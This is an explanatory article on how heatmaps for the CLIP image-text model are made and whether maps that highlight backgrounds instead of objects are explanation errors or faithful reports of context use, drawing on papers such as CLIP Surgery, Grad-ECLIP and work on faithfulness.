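# Whether CLIP heatmaps that highlight the background are wrong or faithful

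## How CLIP scores an image and how heatmaps are made from it

CLIP, short for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training, is a pair of neural networks that OpenAI released in 2021. Given a picture and a piece of text, it returns a single number for how well they match. People use that number to sort photographs into categories and to search image collections with words. Researchers can't tell from the number what in the picture produced it, so they draw heatmaps by laying colours over the picture, usually red where some method assigns a high value and blue where it assigns a low one.

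CLIP heatmaps often look wrong. *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) shows a picture that CLIP correctly labels as a water ouzel (an older name for the dipper), but the heatmap marks the water around the bird. Some researchers think the fault lies in the map, some think it lies in CLIP, and some doubt that the most common kind of map has anything to do with CLIP's score. To follow this disagreement, readers need to know how CLIP computes that score.

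### From a picture and a text to one number

CLIP's two networks are an image encoder, which turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers), and a text encoder, which turns a text into a vector of the same length. These vectors are called embeddings. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained both encoders from scratch on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. Each training step used 32,768 pairs, which gives more than a billion possible pairings of an image with a text. Only 32,768 of these pairings are real. The training was "contrastive", meaning that it adjusted the encoders to give real pairs similar embeddings and false pairs dissimilar ones. In effect, CLIP has to pick the right text for each image out of the whole batch, and the right image for each text.

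That objective doesn't specify where anything is in the picture. A caption belongs to the whole picture, so any visual feature that helps identify the right caption lowers the training error, whether it is part of the subject, such as a bird's feathers, or part of the background, such as ripples on the water.

To use CLIP as a classifier, people write a short text for each label, score the image against each text, and choose the label whose text scores highest.

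Radford and colleagues built some of CLIP's image encoders as convolutional networks and others as vision transformers. Heatmap papers tend to use the transformers, often the version called ViT-B/16. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer.

1. The encoder cuts the picture into squares. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels and squares of 16 by 16 pixels give a grid of 14 by 14, or 196 patches.
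2. A learned matrix turns each patch into a vector of 768 numbers, and the encoder adds a second learned vector that marks the patch's position. The result is a patch token.
3. The encoder puts one extra vector in front of the 196, the class token. It corresponds to no part of the picture and starts out the same for every image.
4. All 197 tokens pass through twelve layers, in which they exchange information. The final state of the class token then stands for the image as a whole.

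The exchange in step 4 happens through self-attention, which comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer. Three learned matrices turn each token into a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query determines what a token looks for in the others, the key determines which queries it matches, and the value is what it hands over. For a token $i$ the layer takes the dot product of its query with every key, turns the results into weights, and adds up the values with those weights:

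$$\text{out}_i=\sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad a_{ij}=\text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors, and the softmax function ensures that the weights are positive and sum to one. Each layer of ViT-B/16 runs twelve of these operations, called heads, in parallel. The layer adds the heads' combined output to each token, then passes each token separately through a small network.

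The class token starts with no information about the image and receives values from the patches at each layer. The patch tokens also change, since from the first layer onward each can receive information from any other patch. By the last layer, the vector at a water position may contain much information that did not come from that patch of water.

CLIP's last step is short. A learned matrix $W_I$ maps the final class token $c$ into the space that images and texts share, which gives the image embedding $z_I$. The text encoder produces the text embedding $z_T$ from a marker that closes the text. The CLIP score is the cosine similarity of the two:

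$$s(I,T)=\cos(z_I,z_T)=\frac{z_I\cdot z_T}{\lVert z_I\rVert\,\lVert z_T\rVert},\qquad z_I=c\,W_I$$

A cosine of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. The convolutional versions of CLIP have no class token. Instead, a pooling layer uses the same attention formula to combine a grid of local vectors into one.

### Similarity maps

The simplest heatmap reuses the formula for the score. Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Visual Explanations for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training*, took the final-layer patch tokens, which CLIP itself leaves unused, and put each of them where the class token would go. For a patch token $p_j$ this gives

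$$m_j=\cos(p_j W_I,\;z_T)$$

With ViT-B/16 the result is 196 numbers, one for each square of the grid. Software stretches the 14 by 14 grid to the size of the photograph and then applies min-max normalisation:

$$M_j=\frac{m_j-\min(m)}{\max(m)-\min(m)}$$

Normalisation sets the lowest value on the map to 0 and the highest to 1. If the patches on the bird have the lowest cosine similarity with the text, 0.200, and the patches on the open water have the highest, 0.210, the bird becomes fully blue and the water fully red. The colours would be the same if the cosines were 0.10 and 0.30. Every similarity map therefore has a red region, even when the text has nothing to do with the picture, such as "a photo of a tractor" for this picture of a bird on a lake.

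A reader therefore cannot tell from the colours whether the difference between bird and water is large or trivial, and cannot compare one map with another. But normalisation alone can't explain why the water is red, because it preserves order. If the water is hotter than the bird on the finished map, the water patches had higher cosines than the bird patches.

A follow-up paper, *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023), described the similarity map as the most direct cue to how CLIP works, since it takes a single run of the network and no further computation. It also found that the map's values were higher on average on the background than on the object in all five versions of CLIP tested.

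### Gradient and relevance methods

A second family of heatmap methods works backward from the score using gradients. A gradient measures how fast the score would change if a number inside the network changed slightly.

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, apply it to the attention weights. In each layer they multiply every attention weight by its gradient, set negative results to zero and average over the heads. That leaves one table per layer, $\bar{A}$, which records how much each token took from each other token in a way that raised the score. A running table $R$ then collects these through the network:

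$$R \leftarrow R+\bar{A}\,R$$

$R$ starts as the identity matrix because before the first layer each token holds only its own content. Multiplying by $R$ accounts for the mixing in earlier layers, so if the class token draws on a patch that has itself drawn on a neighbour, the neighbour gets some of the credit. After the last layer, the patch entries in the class token's row of $R$ form the heatmap.

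Attention weights are only half of what a layer passes on, however. They fix how much of a patch's value gets through, while the value holds the content. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Grad-ECLIP*, also found that CLIP's attention is very sparse, with a few patches taking most of the weight, so that maps built on it come out as scattered dots. Their own method brings the values in. They look at what the last attention layer hands to the class token and treat the CLIP score as a weighted sum of the numbers in that vector, with the gradients as the weights $w_c$. Since the vector is itself a sum over patches, the score splits into one share per patch:

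$$H_i=\max\!\Big(0,\;\sum_c w_c\,\lambda_i\,v_{ic}\Big)$$

In this formula, $v_{ic}$ is the $c$-th number in the value vector of patch $i$. The factor $\lambda_i$ should be the attention weight, but because of the sparseness, Zhao and colleagues replace it with a looser measure, the match between query and key rescaled to run from 0 to 1. This makes the maps fuller, but it departs from the arithmetic that justified them, because the shares no longer add up to the approximated score.

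Both methods discard negative contributions. A region that pulled the score down looks just as cold as one that did nothing.

### Perturbation methods

Another way to make a heatmap is to hide parts of the image and measure how the score changes, without using the network's internals. RISE, a well-known method, does this with many random masks and uses the resulting scores to work out which regions matter. The approach is easy to understand and works on any model, but it takes many runs, and the result depends on what replaces the hidden part. A black square, noise or a blur may itself change the score, separately from the effect of removing what was there.

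Agarwal and colleagues try to avoid the fill. They first sort CLIP's patch tokens into clusters of similar vectors; in the clusterings that they illustrate there are seven per image. In the lake picture one cluster might cover the bird and another the open water. Then they run the encoder again, once per cluster, and in every layer and head they set the attention scores toward the patches of that cluster to minus infinity. After the softmax those patches have a weight of exactly zero, and no other token can draw on them. If $s$ is the original score and $s_k$ the score with cluster $k$ blocked, the importance of the cluster is

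$$w_k=\frac{s-s_k}{\sum_j (s-s_j)}$$

and every patch in the cluster gets that value on the map. Agarwal and colleagues argue that this keeps the input intact, which is true of the pixels, although an encoder with a whole region cut out of its attention is also operating under conditions that its training never included.

Much like min-max normalisation, the division in that formula shows how the drops in score compare with each other but hides how large they were. A deeper problem is that hiding one region at a time can miss regions that matter. If the score stays high as long as either the bird or the water is visible, blocking just one of them barely lowers it, so both appear unimportant, even though blocking both together would lower it sharply.

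These heatmaps usually concern the score for a single text, but the label CLIP assigns depends on how the scores for many texts compare. If hiding the water lowers the score for "water ouzel" but lowers the scores for all other water birds by more, then the water raised the "water ouzel" score without helping CLIP choose that label over the others.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

Whether the red water counts as a mistake depends on whether we want the explanation to be plausible or faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which is about language models, separates these two criteria, which researchers often confuse. Plausibility is how well an explanation agrees with what a person would expect, and so how convincing it is. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model computed for this input.

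An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, and vice versa. A heatmap that highlights the bird is plausible because a person would identify the species by looking at the bird. If CLIP scored the image on the water, that map is unfaithful. It is also harmful in a way that an implausible map is not, because people are unlikely to question it. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the model reached it.

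Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from this distinction that human judgement should play no part in measuring faithfulness. People can't tell by looking whether an explanation matches the model's computation. If they understood the computation that well, they would not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg also reject measuring faithfulness against answers that people have supplied in advance, because an explanation method has to work on a model's wrong predictions as well as its right ones.

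Jacovi and Goldberg point out that a heatmap amounts to a claim that some parts of the input mattered more to the decision than others, and that one can test this claim by erasing those parts. The test assumes that the parts contribute independently of each other, an assumption they report without endorsing. It fails in the either-or case above, where the contributions of the bird and the water depend on each other. Partly for reasons like this, Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no explanation of a complex model will be perfectly faithful, and they want researchers to ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs.

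With that distinction in hand, there are three ways to read the red water on the lake:

- The bird earned the score, and a fault in the method that drew the map put the heat on the water.
- The map is faithful, either because the score did depend on the water or because the tokens at water positions hold information about the whole picture, bird included.
- The map displays a quantity that plays no part in producing the score, so it cannot explain the score at all, whichever region it marks.

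## The case that the maps are explanation errors

Two papers by Li and colleagues make the fullest case that the heat on the water is a mistake. ECLIP (Explainable CLIP), presented in 2022, trains a small addition to CLIP to produce better maps. CLIP Surgery, which followed in 2023 and was revised in 2024, needs no training. Li and colleagues sometimes place the fault in CLIP itself, which they describe as preferring the background, and sometimes in the heatmap. The second explanation is stronger, because CLIP recognises objects well and both repairs leave its choice of label unchanged. On that explanation, the score came from the bird, and something in the making of the heatmap reversed the colours.

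### How large the effect is

Li and colleagues devised the mean score contrast, or mSC, to measure the effect. For each of an image's labels, they average the normalised map over the object's hand-drawn mask and subtract the average over everything else. They then average the results over images and over classes. The scale runs from −100 to 100. An mSC of −20 means that the background scores higher than the object by a fifth of the map's range on average. Because the map is normalised, this may still be a tiny difference in cosine similarity.

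They computed it for five CLIP image encoders (two convolutional ResNets and three vision transformers) on four datasets. Each cell below gives the value for the raw similarity map, then the value after CLIP Surgery.

| Encoder | ImageNet-S50 | VOC 2012 | PASCAL Context | COCO 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | −26.50 → 43.28 | −27.88 → 44.60 | −14.02 → 32.44 | −19.17 → 33.80 |
| ResNet-101 | −23.30 → 43.22 | −23.48 → 44.07 | −9.90 → 32.21 | −17.31 → 35.50 |
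| ViT-B/32 | −21.86 → 36.72 | −24.06 → 41.15 | −17.68 → 32.90 | −21.02 → 31.35 |
| ViT-B/16 | −18.84 → 36.50 | −19.86 → 41.64 | −16.73 → 34.32 | −23.37 → 35.43 |
| ViT-L/14 | −18.34 → 28.25 | −24.42 → 34.89 | −20.26 → 28.11 | −27.51 → 32.54 |

All twenty raw values are negative, from −9.90 to −27.88, and all twenty repaired values are positive.

The labels in the PASCAL Context column include "stuff", the field's word for regions without a definite shape, such as grass or sky. If CLIP's maps simply favoured scenery, the map for "sky" would favour the sky, and labels like that would raise the average. The two ResNets do have less negative values in this column, but all five encoders stay below zero. Li and colleagues give no separate figures for the stuff labels, so we can't tell from this column whether the maps favour scenery or whatever the text leaves out. Favouring whatever the text leaves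 out would fit an inverted map better than a model that relies on scenery.

Other researchers find the same inversion, so it is real, and the dispute is about what it means. In *The Explainability Illusion*, Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026) counted images instead of averaging scores. With ViT-B/16, they found that patches on the object had a higher average score than background patches in only 2.0% of images when reading the tokens one layer before the end, and in 14.3% when reading the final layer, as Li and colleagues do. They also tested 29 models from OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP, and found the inversion in all of them. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) likewise reports low similarity between the words for an object and the patches that contain it.

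### Two suspects: pooling and self-attention

Li and colleagues named two different causes a year apart. In 2022 they blamed pooling, the step that merges the local vectors into one.

They first ruled out poor image features as the cause. They started the image encoder from DINO, a model trained on unlabelled images whose attention follows objects much better than CLIP's, and the similarity map was still inverted. Then they froze CLIP and trained only a new pair of linear projections on top of it, using three million captioned images and a different way of pooling the patch tokens each time. The mSC was −13.86 with attention pooling and −4.11 with plain averaging. It rose to 16.67 with max pooling, which takes the largest value from any patch at each position in the vector. ECLIP is the max-pooling version, but it also uses DINO's attention map during training to emphasise certain patches,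 which raised the mSC to 26.16.

They attributed this to "semantic shift", in which averaging moves features away from the places where they belong. For each of the 512 channels, they found the patch whose value was closest to the pooled value, once under max pooling and once under attention pooling. In images where the object filled between a quarter and three quarters of the frame, the two patches were on opposite sides of the object's outline in about 248 channels.

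That measurement is weaker evidence than it looks, because an average has to fall near some patch's value, and the nearest patch need not have contributed much to it. The max-pooling result is stronger, but it concerns a newly trained readout. It shows that the patch tokens contain enough information about the object for *some* projection to match the object's patches with its name. It doesn't show whether CLIP's own score used that information. Li and colleagues also didn't explain why CLIP should be more sensitive to pooling than models trained only on images.

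In 2023 they attributed the problem to self-attention instead. Separate matrices produce the queries, keys and values, and CLIP's training never specifies where anything is, so a patch on the bird need not draw on other bird patches. If its query matches the keys of the water patches, it takes in information about the water, and water patches can take in information about the bird in the same way. The map then shows correct cosine similarities for the patch features, but at locations that don't match the content those features describe.

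Li and colleagues took the patch with the highest score on the similarity map and measured how much of its last-layer attention went to the object. The share was usually low with CLIP's own attention and high with their replacement. But this evidence is circular, because the highest-scoring patch on an inverted map tends to lie on the background, and a background patch should attend mostly to background if attention links similar patches.

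There is also a comparison that the self-attention account has trouble with. Schaffer and colleagues made the same kind of map for vision transformers trained as ordinary image classifiers. These have the same three matrices, and their labels contain no information about location either. Yet most of them favour the object, several in more than 98% of images. So mismatched queries and keys can't be enough to invert a map, and neither can the lack of local supervision. Something else about CLIP's training has to come in. (It isn't just the particular contrastive loss, since Schaffer and colleagues trained a similar model with a loss that treats each image-text pair separately, and its maps were inverted too.)

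### CLIP Surgery step by step

The better evidence for the self-attention account comes from intervening on self-attention. CLIP Surgery makes two changes to how the patch tokens are computed and one to how they are turned into a map.

The first change replaces the attention weights. With $Q$, $K$ and $V$ for the tables of queries, keys and values, $\sigma$ for the softmax and $s$ for a scaling factor, CLIP computes the expression on the left and CLIP Surgery the one on the right:

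$$\sigma(s\,QK^{\top})\,V \quad\longrightarrow\quad \sigma(s\,VV^{\top})\,V$$

In value-value attention, a patch attends more to patches whose values are more similar to its own. A patch on the bird's wing attends most to itself and then, ideally, to the rest of the bird, so it still represents the bird.

Li and colleagues wanted to do this in several layers, but each layer of CLIP expects the input that it met in training. When they changed several layers directly, the model became unstable and the mSC was −7.73. Their way round this is a second path. The original network runs untouched from start to finish. From layer $d$ onward (they use the seventh of twelve), value-value attention $f$ takes its input $x_i$ from the original path, and its outputs add up in a separate running total:

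$$\hat{x}_{i+1}=\begin{cases} f(x_i)+x_i & i=d\\ f(x_i)+\hat{x}_i & i>d\end{cases}$$

The second path also leaves out the feed-forward networks, the small networks that process each token separately after attention. Li and colleagues had compared each component's output with the texts of the correct labels. The last feed-forward network's output had a cosine similarity of only 0.1231 with those texts, lower than the finished image embedding has with wrong labels. They concluded that these networks push the features toward wrong answers. That is a strong conclusion to draw from this measurement, because CLIP adds its components' outputs together, and a vector that points away from the text on its own can still be useful in the sum.

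The last change acts on the map. Each patch has a cosine with each label's text, and CLIP Surgery subtracts what the labels have in common. Li and colleagues write this channel by channel, but after the summation it comes to the following, where $m_{jt}$ is the cosine between patch $j$ and text $t$, and $N$ is the number of texts:

$$S_{jt}=m_{jt}-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}w_k\,m_{jk}$$

The weights $w_k$ average one and are larger for labels that CLIP scores highly on the whole image. Suppose an open-water patch has a cosine of 0.210 with "water ouzel" and 0.209 on average with all the labels, while a bird patch has 0.200 and 0.192. The water is hotter in the raw map because it matches all the labels slightly better. Subtracting each patch's average leaves 0.001 for the water and 0.008 for the bird, so the bird, which matches "water ouzel" in particular, becomes hotter. When there is only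 one text, Li and colleagues subtract the similarity to an empty text instead.

On PASCAL Context with ViT-B/16, the raw map has an mSC of −16.73. The two changes to the encoder raise it to 31.15, and the subtraction raises it further to 34.32. Changing only the last layer's attention, apparently with the subtraction still on, gives 29.13. A second path built only from feed-forward networks gives −4.28.

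Changing the rule for what attends to what is enough to correct the inverted map, which is decent evidence that attention matters, but it isn't conclusive. Schaffer and colleagues found the inversion *stronger* one layer before the end, before the last layer's attention has run, so the inversion can't start in the last layer. Li and colleagues also report no result for the subtraction alone, and the lake example shows that subtraction can flip a map without any change to attention. If it does so on real images, much of the inversion comes from something that all texts share.

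### The map for an empty text

One of the two best arguments for the error view starts from this possibility. Besides the general tilt toward the background, CLIP's similarity maps have small hot spots scattered in places unrelated to the label. Li and colleagues gave CLIP an empty text, with only the start and end markers, and drew its map. The hot spots appeared in nearly the same places as for real class names. Li and colleagues then measured the distance between the empty map and the maps for correct labels across PASCAL Context, and found that it was also small.

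An empty text names no object, so if a spot on the lake is as hot for the empty text as for "water ouzel", the heat can't be evidence for a water ouzel. It can't be helpful context either, since heat from context should fade when the text no longer names the bird. Li and colleagues suggest that CLIP has learned features for a vast number of categories, that most of these features are irrelevant to any one text, and that the irrelevant ones cause the spots.

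The argument is good, and it needs no object masks. But an empty text also has an embedding, and the test detects whatever that embedding shares with the embeddings of class names. This shared part may well raise CLIP's score for the picture, though it raises the scores of all the labels together. Li and colleagues themselves point out that subtracting it doesn't change which label comes first for an image. So the spots don't help explain why CLIP chose "water ouzel" over "black swan", but they may help explain why the score for "water ouzel" is 0.3 and not 0.2.

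The test also concerns the spots, not the background tilt, which Li and colleagues treat as a separate problem with its own cause. They don't report how much of the tilt remains when the text is empty.

### One score, maps of opposite sign

The other argument compares methods that Li and colleagues ran on the same encoder, ViT-B/16, and the same images from ImageNet-S50. The raw similarity map has an mSC of −18.84, and Grad-CAM, a widely used method that weights each channel of a feature map by its average gradient, has −11.05. Two other methods have positive values. pLRP, which passes the score backward through the network and divides it among the inputs of each layer, has 10.33. The gradient-weighted attention method of Chefer and colleagues, which Li and colleagues list as Bi-Modal, has 6.77. Each method's mSC has the same sign on all four datasets.

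Each method explains the same score from the same network. If a map's red regions show where the score came from, they can't be mostly background under one method and mostly object under another, so at least one of the methods is wrong about CLIP. Anyone who takes the red water as proof that CLIP relies on the water has to explain why pLRP, applied to the same computation, tends to highlight the object instead.

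More recent work also supports the view that the maps are explanation errors. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (2023) splits the image embedding into the direct contributions of different image areas, and its heatmaps highlight the objects that the text describes. *TeD-Loc* (2025), which presents a method for locating objects from image-level labels, also tests the plain product of patch and text embeddings in unmodified CLIP. This product locates objects poorly, and the paper concludes that the embedding of a class name need not correlate with the patches.

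This strongly supports the error view because it shows that the sign depends partly on the method, but it doesn't show that the methods with positive signs are the faithful ones. Their values are small, 6.77 on a scale that goes up to 100, and the method of Chefer and colleagues discards negative contributions. An average over many images is also compatible with CLIP relying on the bird in most pictures and on the water in some. Grad-CAM's own sign changes with the model, and its value on the same dataset is 1.30 when ResNet-50 replaces ViT-B/16.

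### Turning the map upside down

Along with ECLIP, Li and colleagues proposed a fix called RCLIP (Reversed CLIP), which replaces every value $M$ on the normalised map with $1-M$, so that red becomes blue. On ImageNet-S50 with ViT-B/16, this raises the mIoU from 27.87 to 48.00. That is higher than pLRP (46.76) and the method of Chefer and colleagues (43.37), both of which need a backward pass through the network for every label.

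The change in mSC tells us nothing here, because reversing a map reverses its mSC by arithmetic. (The 2023 paper gives 16.14 for RCLIP and not 18.84, so the two rows probably come from slightly different settings. In the 2022 paper the two values mirror each other exactly, and the mIoU rises from 27.94 to 47.38, so the gain itself is solid.)

The gain in mIoU from inverting the maps is informative, especially given how the maps were scored. Turning a heatmap into a mask requires a threshold, and in 2022 Li and colleagues chose the best one for each image. Even a useless map can therefore score at least the object's share of the frame, because one possible threshold marks the whole picture. The raw maps of all five encoders score between 27.87 and 28.18 on ImageNet-S50. Five quite different networks would be unlikely to score so similarly unless they were all at that minimum. The raw map is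 therefore probably of no use for outlining the object, but the inverted map is fairly good.

This shows that the map isn't noise, because reversing noise would only produce more noise. CLIP's patch tokens separate the object from its surroundings fairly reliably, and the object gets the lower values.

A test from outside the explanation literature supports the same conclusion without using masks. In *AnchorPrune*, Oh and Kim (2026) tried to speed up LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images using CLIP's patch tokens, by keeping only some of those tokens. Part of their method ranks the patches by similarity to the question. When they kept 32 of 576 tokens and ranked the most similar patches first, the model scored 74.2 on POPE, a benchmark that tests whether a model reports objects that aren't in the image. When they ranked the *least* similar first, it scored 85.3, close to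 the 85.8 it scores with all 576. On a benchmark of text in images, the ranking order made little difference. Oh and Kim don't claim that CLIP's similarities are inverted in general, and what a language model needs to answer a question isn't necessarily what produced a CLIP score. But low-similarity patches do seem to hold much of what matters in a picture.

The rise in mIoU after reversal doesn't show whether the original or the reversed map is faithful. Suppose CLIP really had scored the lake picture on the water, and a faithful map marked the water precisely. Reversing that map would outline the bird well, and the mIoU would jump in the same way. The gain therefore fits Li and colleagues' view and the opposite view equally well.

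The reversed map may not be specific to the bird. If maps for different texts have a lot in common, as the empty-text test suggests, the reversed map might separate objects from background whatever the text is. One test would be to reverse the map for "a photo of a tractor" on the lake picture and see whether it outlines the bird. CLIP Surgery's map for the correct label reaches 62.41 mIoU, well above the reversed map, so the method must do more than flip the map's sign.

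### Object masks as the standard of correctness

All the mSC and mIoU figures assume that a map is right when it marks the object that people outlined. In 2022 Li and colleagues defended this assumption by noting that the raw maps go "against human understanding", which is true but concerns plausibility. By Jacovi and Goldberg's standard, a test of faithfulness should not involve human judgement about where the evidence lies. If CLIP did use the water, the faithful map would have a negative mSC, and a repair that made it positive would hide CLIP's use of the water. Agarwal and colleagues took this possibility seriously enough to build a benchmark around it, which places each of 33 object classes in front of many different backgrounds to separate the influence of the object from that of the background.

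The objection seriously weakens some of the evidence, but not the comparison of methods or the empty-text test. The comparison uses masks only to show that two maps disagree, and if they do, at least one is unfaithful regardless of which region people prefer. The empty-text test doesn't use masks.

Schaffer and colleagues trained small vision transformers on artificial images whose backgrounds held no context for a model to learn. Each 20-by-20-pixel image had an 8-by-8-pixel "object" in a random position, surrounded by noise that was statistically independent of the object. Most of the 232 models trained with a contrastive loss still gave inverted maps when the object's pixels varied much more or much less than the noise. A highlighted background is therefore not enough to show that the model found evidence there. This result doesn't show that CLIP ignores real backgrounds, and background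 tokens may still have picked up information about the object through attention.

Schaffer and colleagues don't think this proves Li and colleagues right. They question whether patch tokens should be expected to match the object's name at all. In one of their synthetic settings, three training runs that differed only in their random starting point gave one map that highlighted the object, one that highlighted the background and one that favoured neither. They also proved a theorem about a one-layer toy transformer whose value matrix depends on an adjustable number $\alpha$. The toy model gives identical, optimal outputs for every $\alpha>0$ and every $\alpha\le-1$, but its patch map favours the object on average when $\alpha$ is positive and the background when $\alpha\le-1$. The loss is the same in both cases, so training doesn't select between them. The toy model is far simpler than CLIP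 and can't be used to predict which kind of map a real network will produce, but it shows that an inverted map needn't be a symptom of a defective model.

If that is right, the error lies in a person reading the red water as CLIP's evidence, rather than in anything inside CLIP. We would also lose the main reason to trust the repaired map, which was that a sound model should produce maps like it. Neither paper runs a deletion or insertion test, so their only support for the repaired maps as explanations is that the maps agree with masks and look right. In 2023 Li and colleagues set aside methods with extra training or extra layers, including ECLIP, arguing that they no longer explain the original CLIP. The same doubt applies to CLIP Surgery, which adds no new weights but reads patch tokens that the original CLIP never computes.

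## The case that the maps report context and global tokens

If object masks can't show that the repaired map is right, the original may be right. Few researchers defend this position outright. Most who notice the red backgrounds want to remove them, including those whose findings best support the original maps. The case for the original maps has to come from research on context and research on global tokens, which support different claims.

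According to the context explanation, the highlighted water itself raised the score. Captions describe scenes, and water makes some captions more likely than others, so CLIP learned to use it. According to the global-token explanation, the water may have contributed nothing. The tokens at water positions hold information about the whole picture, including the bird, so the map correctly shows which tokens raised the score but can mislead readers about which pixels did.

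Both versions assume that a map can miss the object and still be right, as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) also argues. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained to name the type of tumour in brain scans. It correctly identified 94.87% of pituitary tumours, but the hottest point of its Grad-CAM map fell inside the tumour in only 7.13% of those scans. Earlier research had found that a model can tell the tumour types in this dataset apart without seeing the tumour, partly from which slice of the brain the scan shows. Akter and colleagues don't claim that their network did this, but if it did, the maps that miss the tumour are the accurate ones.

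### Why CLIP would learn to use the water

CLIP's training rewards any feature that helps to pick out the right caption, scenery included. Peng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition*, turn this into a mathematical argument. They measure how strongly an object $x$ and a scene $z$ go together by their pointwise mutual information:

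$$\text{PMI}(x,z)=\log\frac{p(x,z)}{p(x)\,p(z)}$$

Suppose that one picture in 100,000 shows a dipper, but one in 1,000 pictures of streams does. The fraction is then 100, so a stream makes a dipper a hundred times more likely. Peng and colleagues derive from CLIP's training objective that frequent pairings pull the embedding of the scene toward the name of the object. They then split the score for a text embedding $t$ into parts, leaving out scaling and a small remainder:

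$$s\approx\langle e_x,t\rangle+\langle e_z,t\rangle+\langle r_{xz},t\rangle$$

Here $e_x$ is the object's part of the image embedding, $e_z$ is the scene's part, and $r_{xz}$ is the part that comes from their combination. If $e_z$ is large, water raises the score for "water ouzel" whether or not there is a bird in the picture.

Peng and colleagues report that CLIP gives scores for object labels to pictures containing only background. They call this hallucination and subtract it, though they keep the combined term because it often helps CLIP get the label right. The existence of these scores is weak evidence, since every picture has some cosine similarity with every text. A better test is whether a picture of a stream with no bird scores higher for "water ouzel" than for birds that live elsewhere. They also define $e_z$ as the average embedding of images with a given scene, but pictures of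 streams often contain water birds, so the "scene" term partly reflects the birds. The argument from the training objective still broadly holds.

The measured effect may still be modest. Agarwal and colleagues attribute only 9.1% of CLIP's errors on ImageNet to the background, although that figure leaves out pictures that CLIP labels correctly because of the background.

The water ouzel picture is one of those. Its heatmap comes from Agarwal and colleagues' blocking method and isn't a similarity map, so the red water means the score fell most when CLIP couldn't use the water. The blocking also starts at the first layer, before the water tokens could collect much information about the bird and pass it on. The context version therefore has direct support for this one picture.

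Context use is a much better defence of particular maps made by methods that track the score than of similarity maps in general. Schaffer and colleagues found inverted maps for more than 85% of images, and it is hard to believe that CLIP relies mainly on the background in all of them. Their models trained on artificial images also often gave inverted maps, even though those images had no context to learn.

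### Wrong maps, or maps that only scored as wrong

Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *gScoreCAM*, open with two heatmaps that they regard as noisy. Both come from RN50x16, a convolutional version of CLIP. In a photograph with luggage, RISE marked the suitcases but also the printed word "baggage". In a tennis photograph, a method called ScoreCAM marked the racket but also the court, and got an IoU of 0.0 for the racket. (IoU, or intersection over union, is the area that two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together.)

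The map highlights the racket even though its IoU is zero. To compute IoU, Chen and colleagues threshold the map, keep the largest connected area above the threshold, and draw the tightest box around that area. If the largest area is on the court, the heat on the racket doesn't affect the score, so a map that marks both the racket and the court can score the same as one that marks only the court.

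The maps may still have been right about CLIP. RISE scored about 8,000 randomly masked copies of the picture, so heat on the word "baggage" means the score tended to be higher when the word was visible. That is quite plausible, because CLIP responds strongly to writing. Chen and colleagues show an apple that CLIP labels "Granny Smith" with 85.6% confidence. With a paper label reading "iPod" on the apple, CLIP gives "iPod" 99.7%. If the printed word raised the luggage score in the same way, RISE was right to mark it, and a box around a suitcase was the wrong way to test the map.

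The heat on the tennis court is harder to judge. The court may have helped CLIP recognise a racket, but ScoreCAM would put some heat there anyway. It uses each of the 3,072 channels in the network's last convolutional layer as a mask over the picture and runs CLIP on every masked picture. It then adds up the channels, giving more weight to those whose masked pictures scored higher. All the weights are positive, so a channel that covers only the court adds some heat there even if its masked picture scored badly.

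Chen and colleagues' method, gScoreCAM, keeps only the 300 channels with the highest average gradients, and its IoU for the racket is 0.649. On COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, it locates 20.83% of objects, compared with 20.43% for ScoreCAM and 7.26% for RISE. But 300 channels picked at random reach 18.55%, so choosing channels by gradient accounts for little of the accuracy. RISE's poor result could mean that CLIP uses a lot of context, or that random masks make noisy maps. A deletion test might have helped to decide between these explanations, but Chen and colleagues judged the maps only by how well they located objects.

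These examples can support only the context version, since RN50x16 has no class token or patch tokens.

### A strange heatmap that was right

When a model gets the right answer for the wrong reason, researchers call this a "Clever Hans" effect, after a horse that seemed to do sums but was reading its master's reactions. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen et al., 2019) brought the name into research on heatmaps. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel et al., 2024) found such an effect in CLIP.

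A simple classifier trained on CLIP's image embeddings to tell apart eight kinds of truck was right 85.0% of the time. BiLRP can show what the embeddings captured by dividing the similarity between two images among pairs of regions, one from each image. For two pictures of garbage trucks, it attributed much of the similarity to a text logo in the lower left corner of both. A person would call that heatmap wrong, and it would score poorly on any measure of overlap with the truck's outline.

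Kauffmann and colleagues then inserted a logo into every picture, so that a logo no longer indicated the kind of truck. Accuracy fell to 80.5%, which showed that CLIP's embeddings did depend on the logo the heatmap had highlighted. Two models trained on images alone, SimCLR and BarlowTwins, relied on the truck instead. Kauffmann and colleagues think that CLIP picks up on writing and faces because these often help to match a picture with its caption. Peng and colleagues give the same reason for CLIP's use of scenery.

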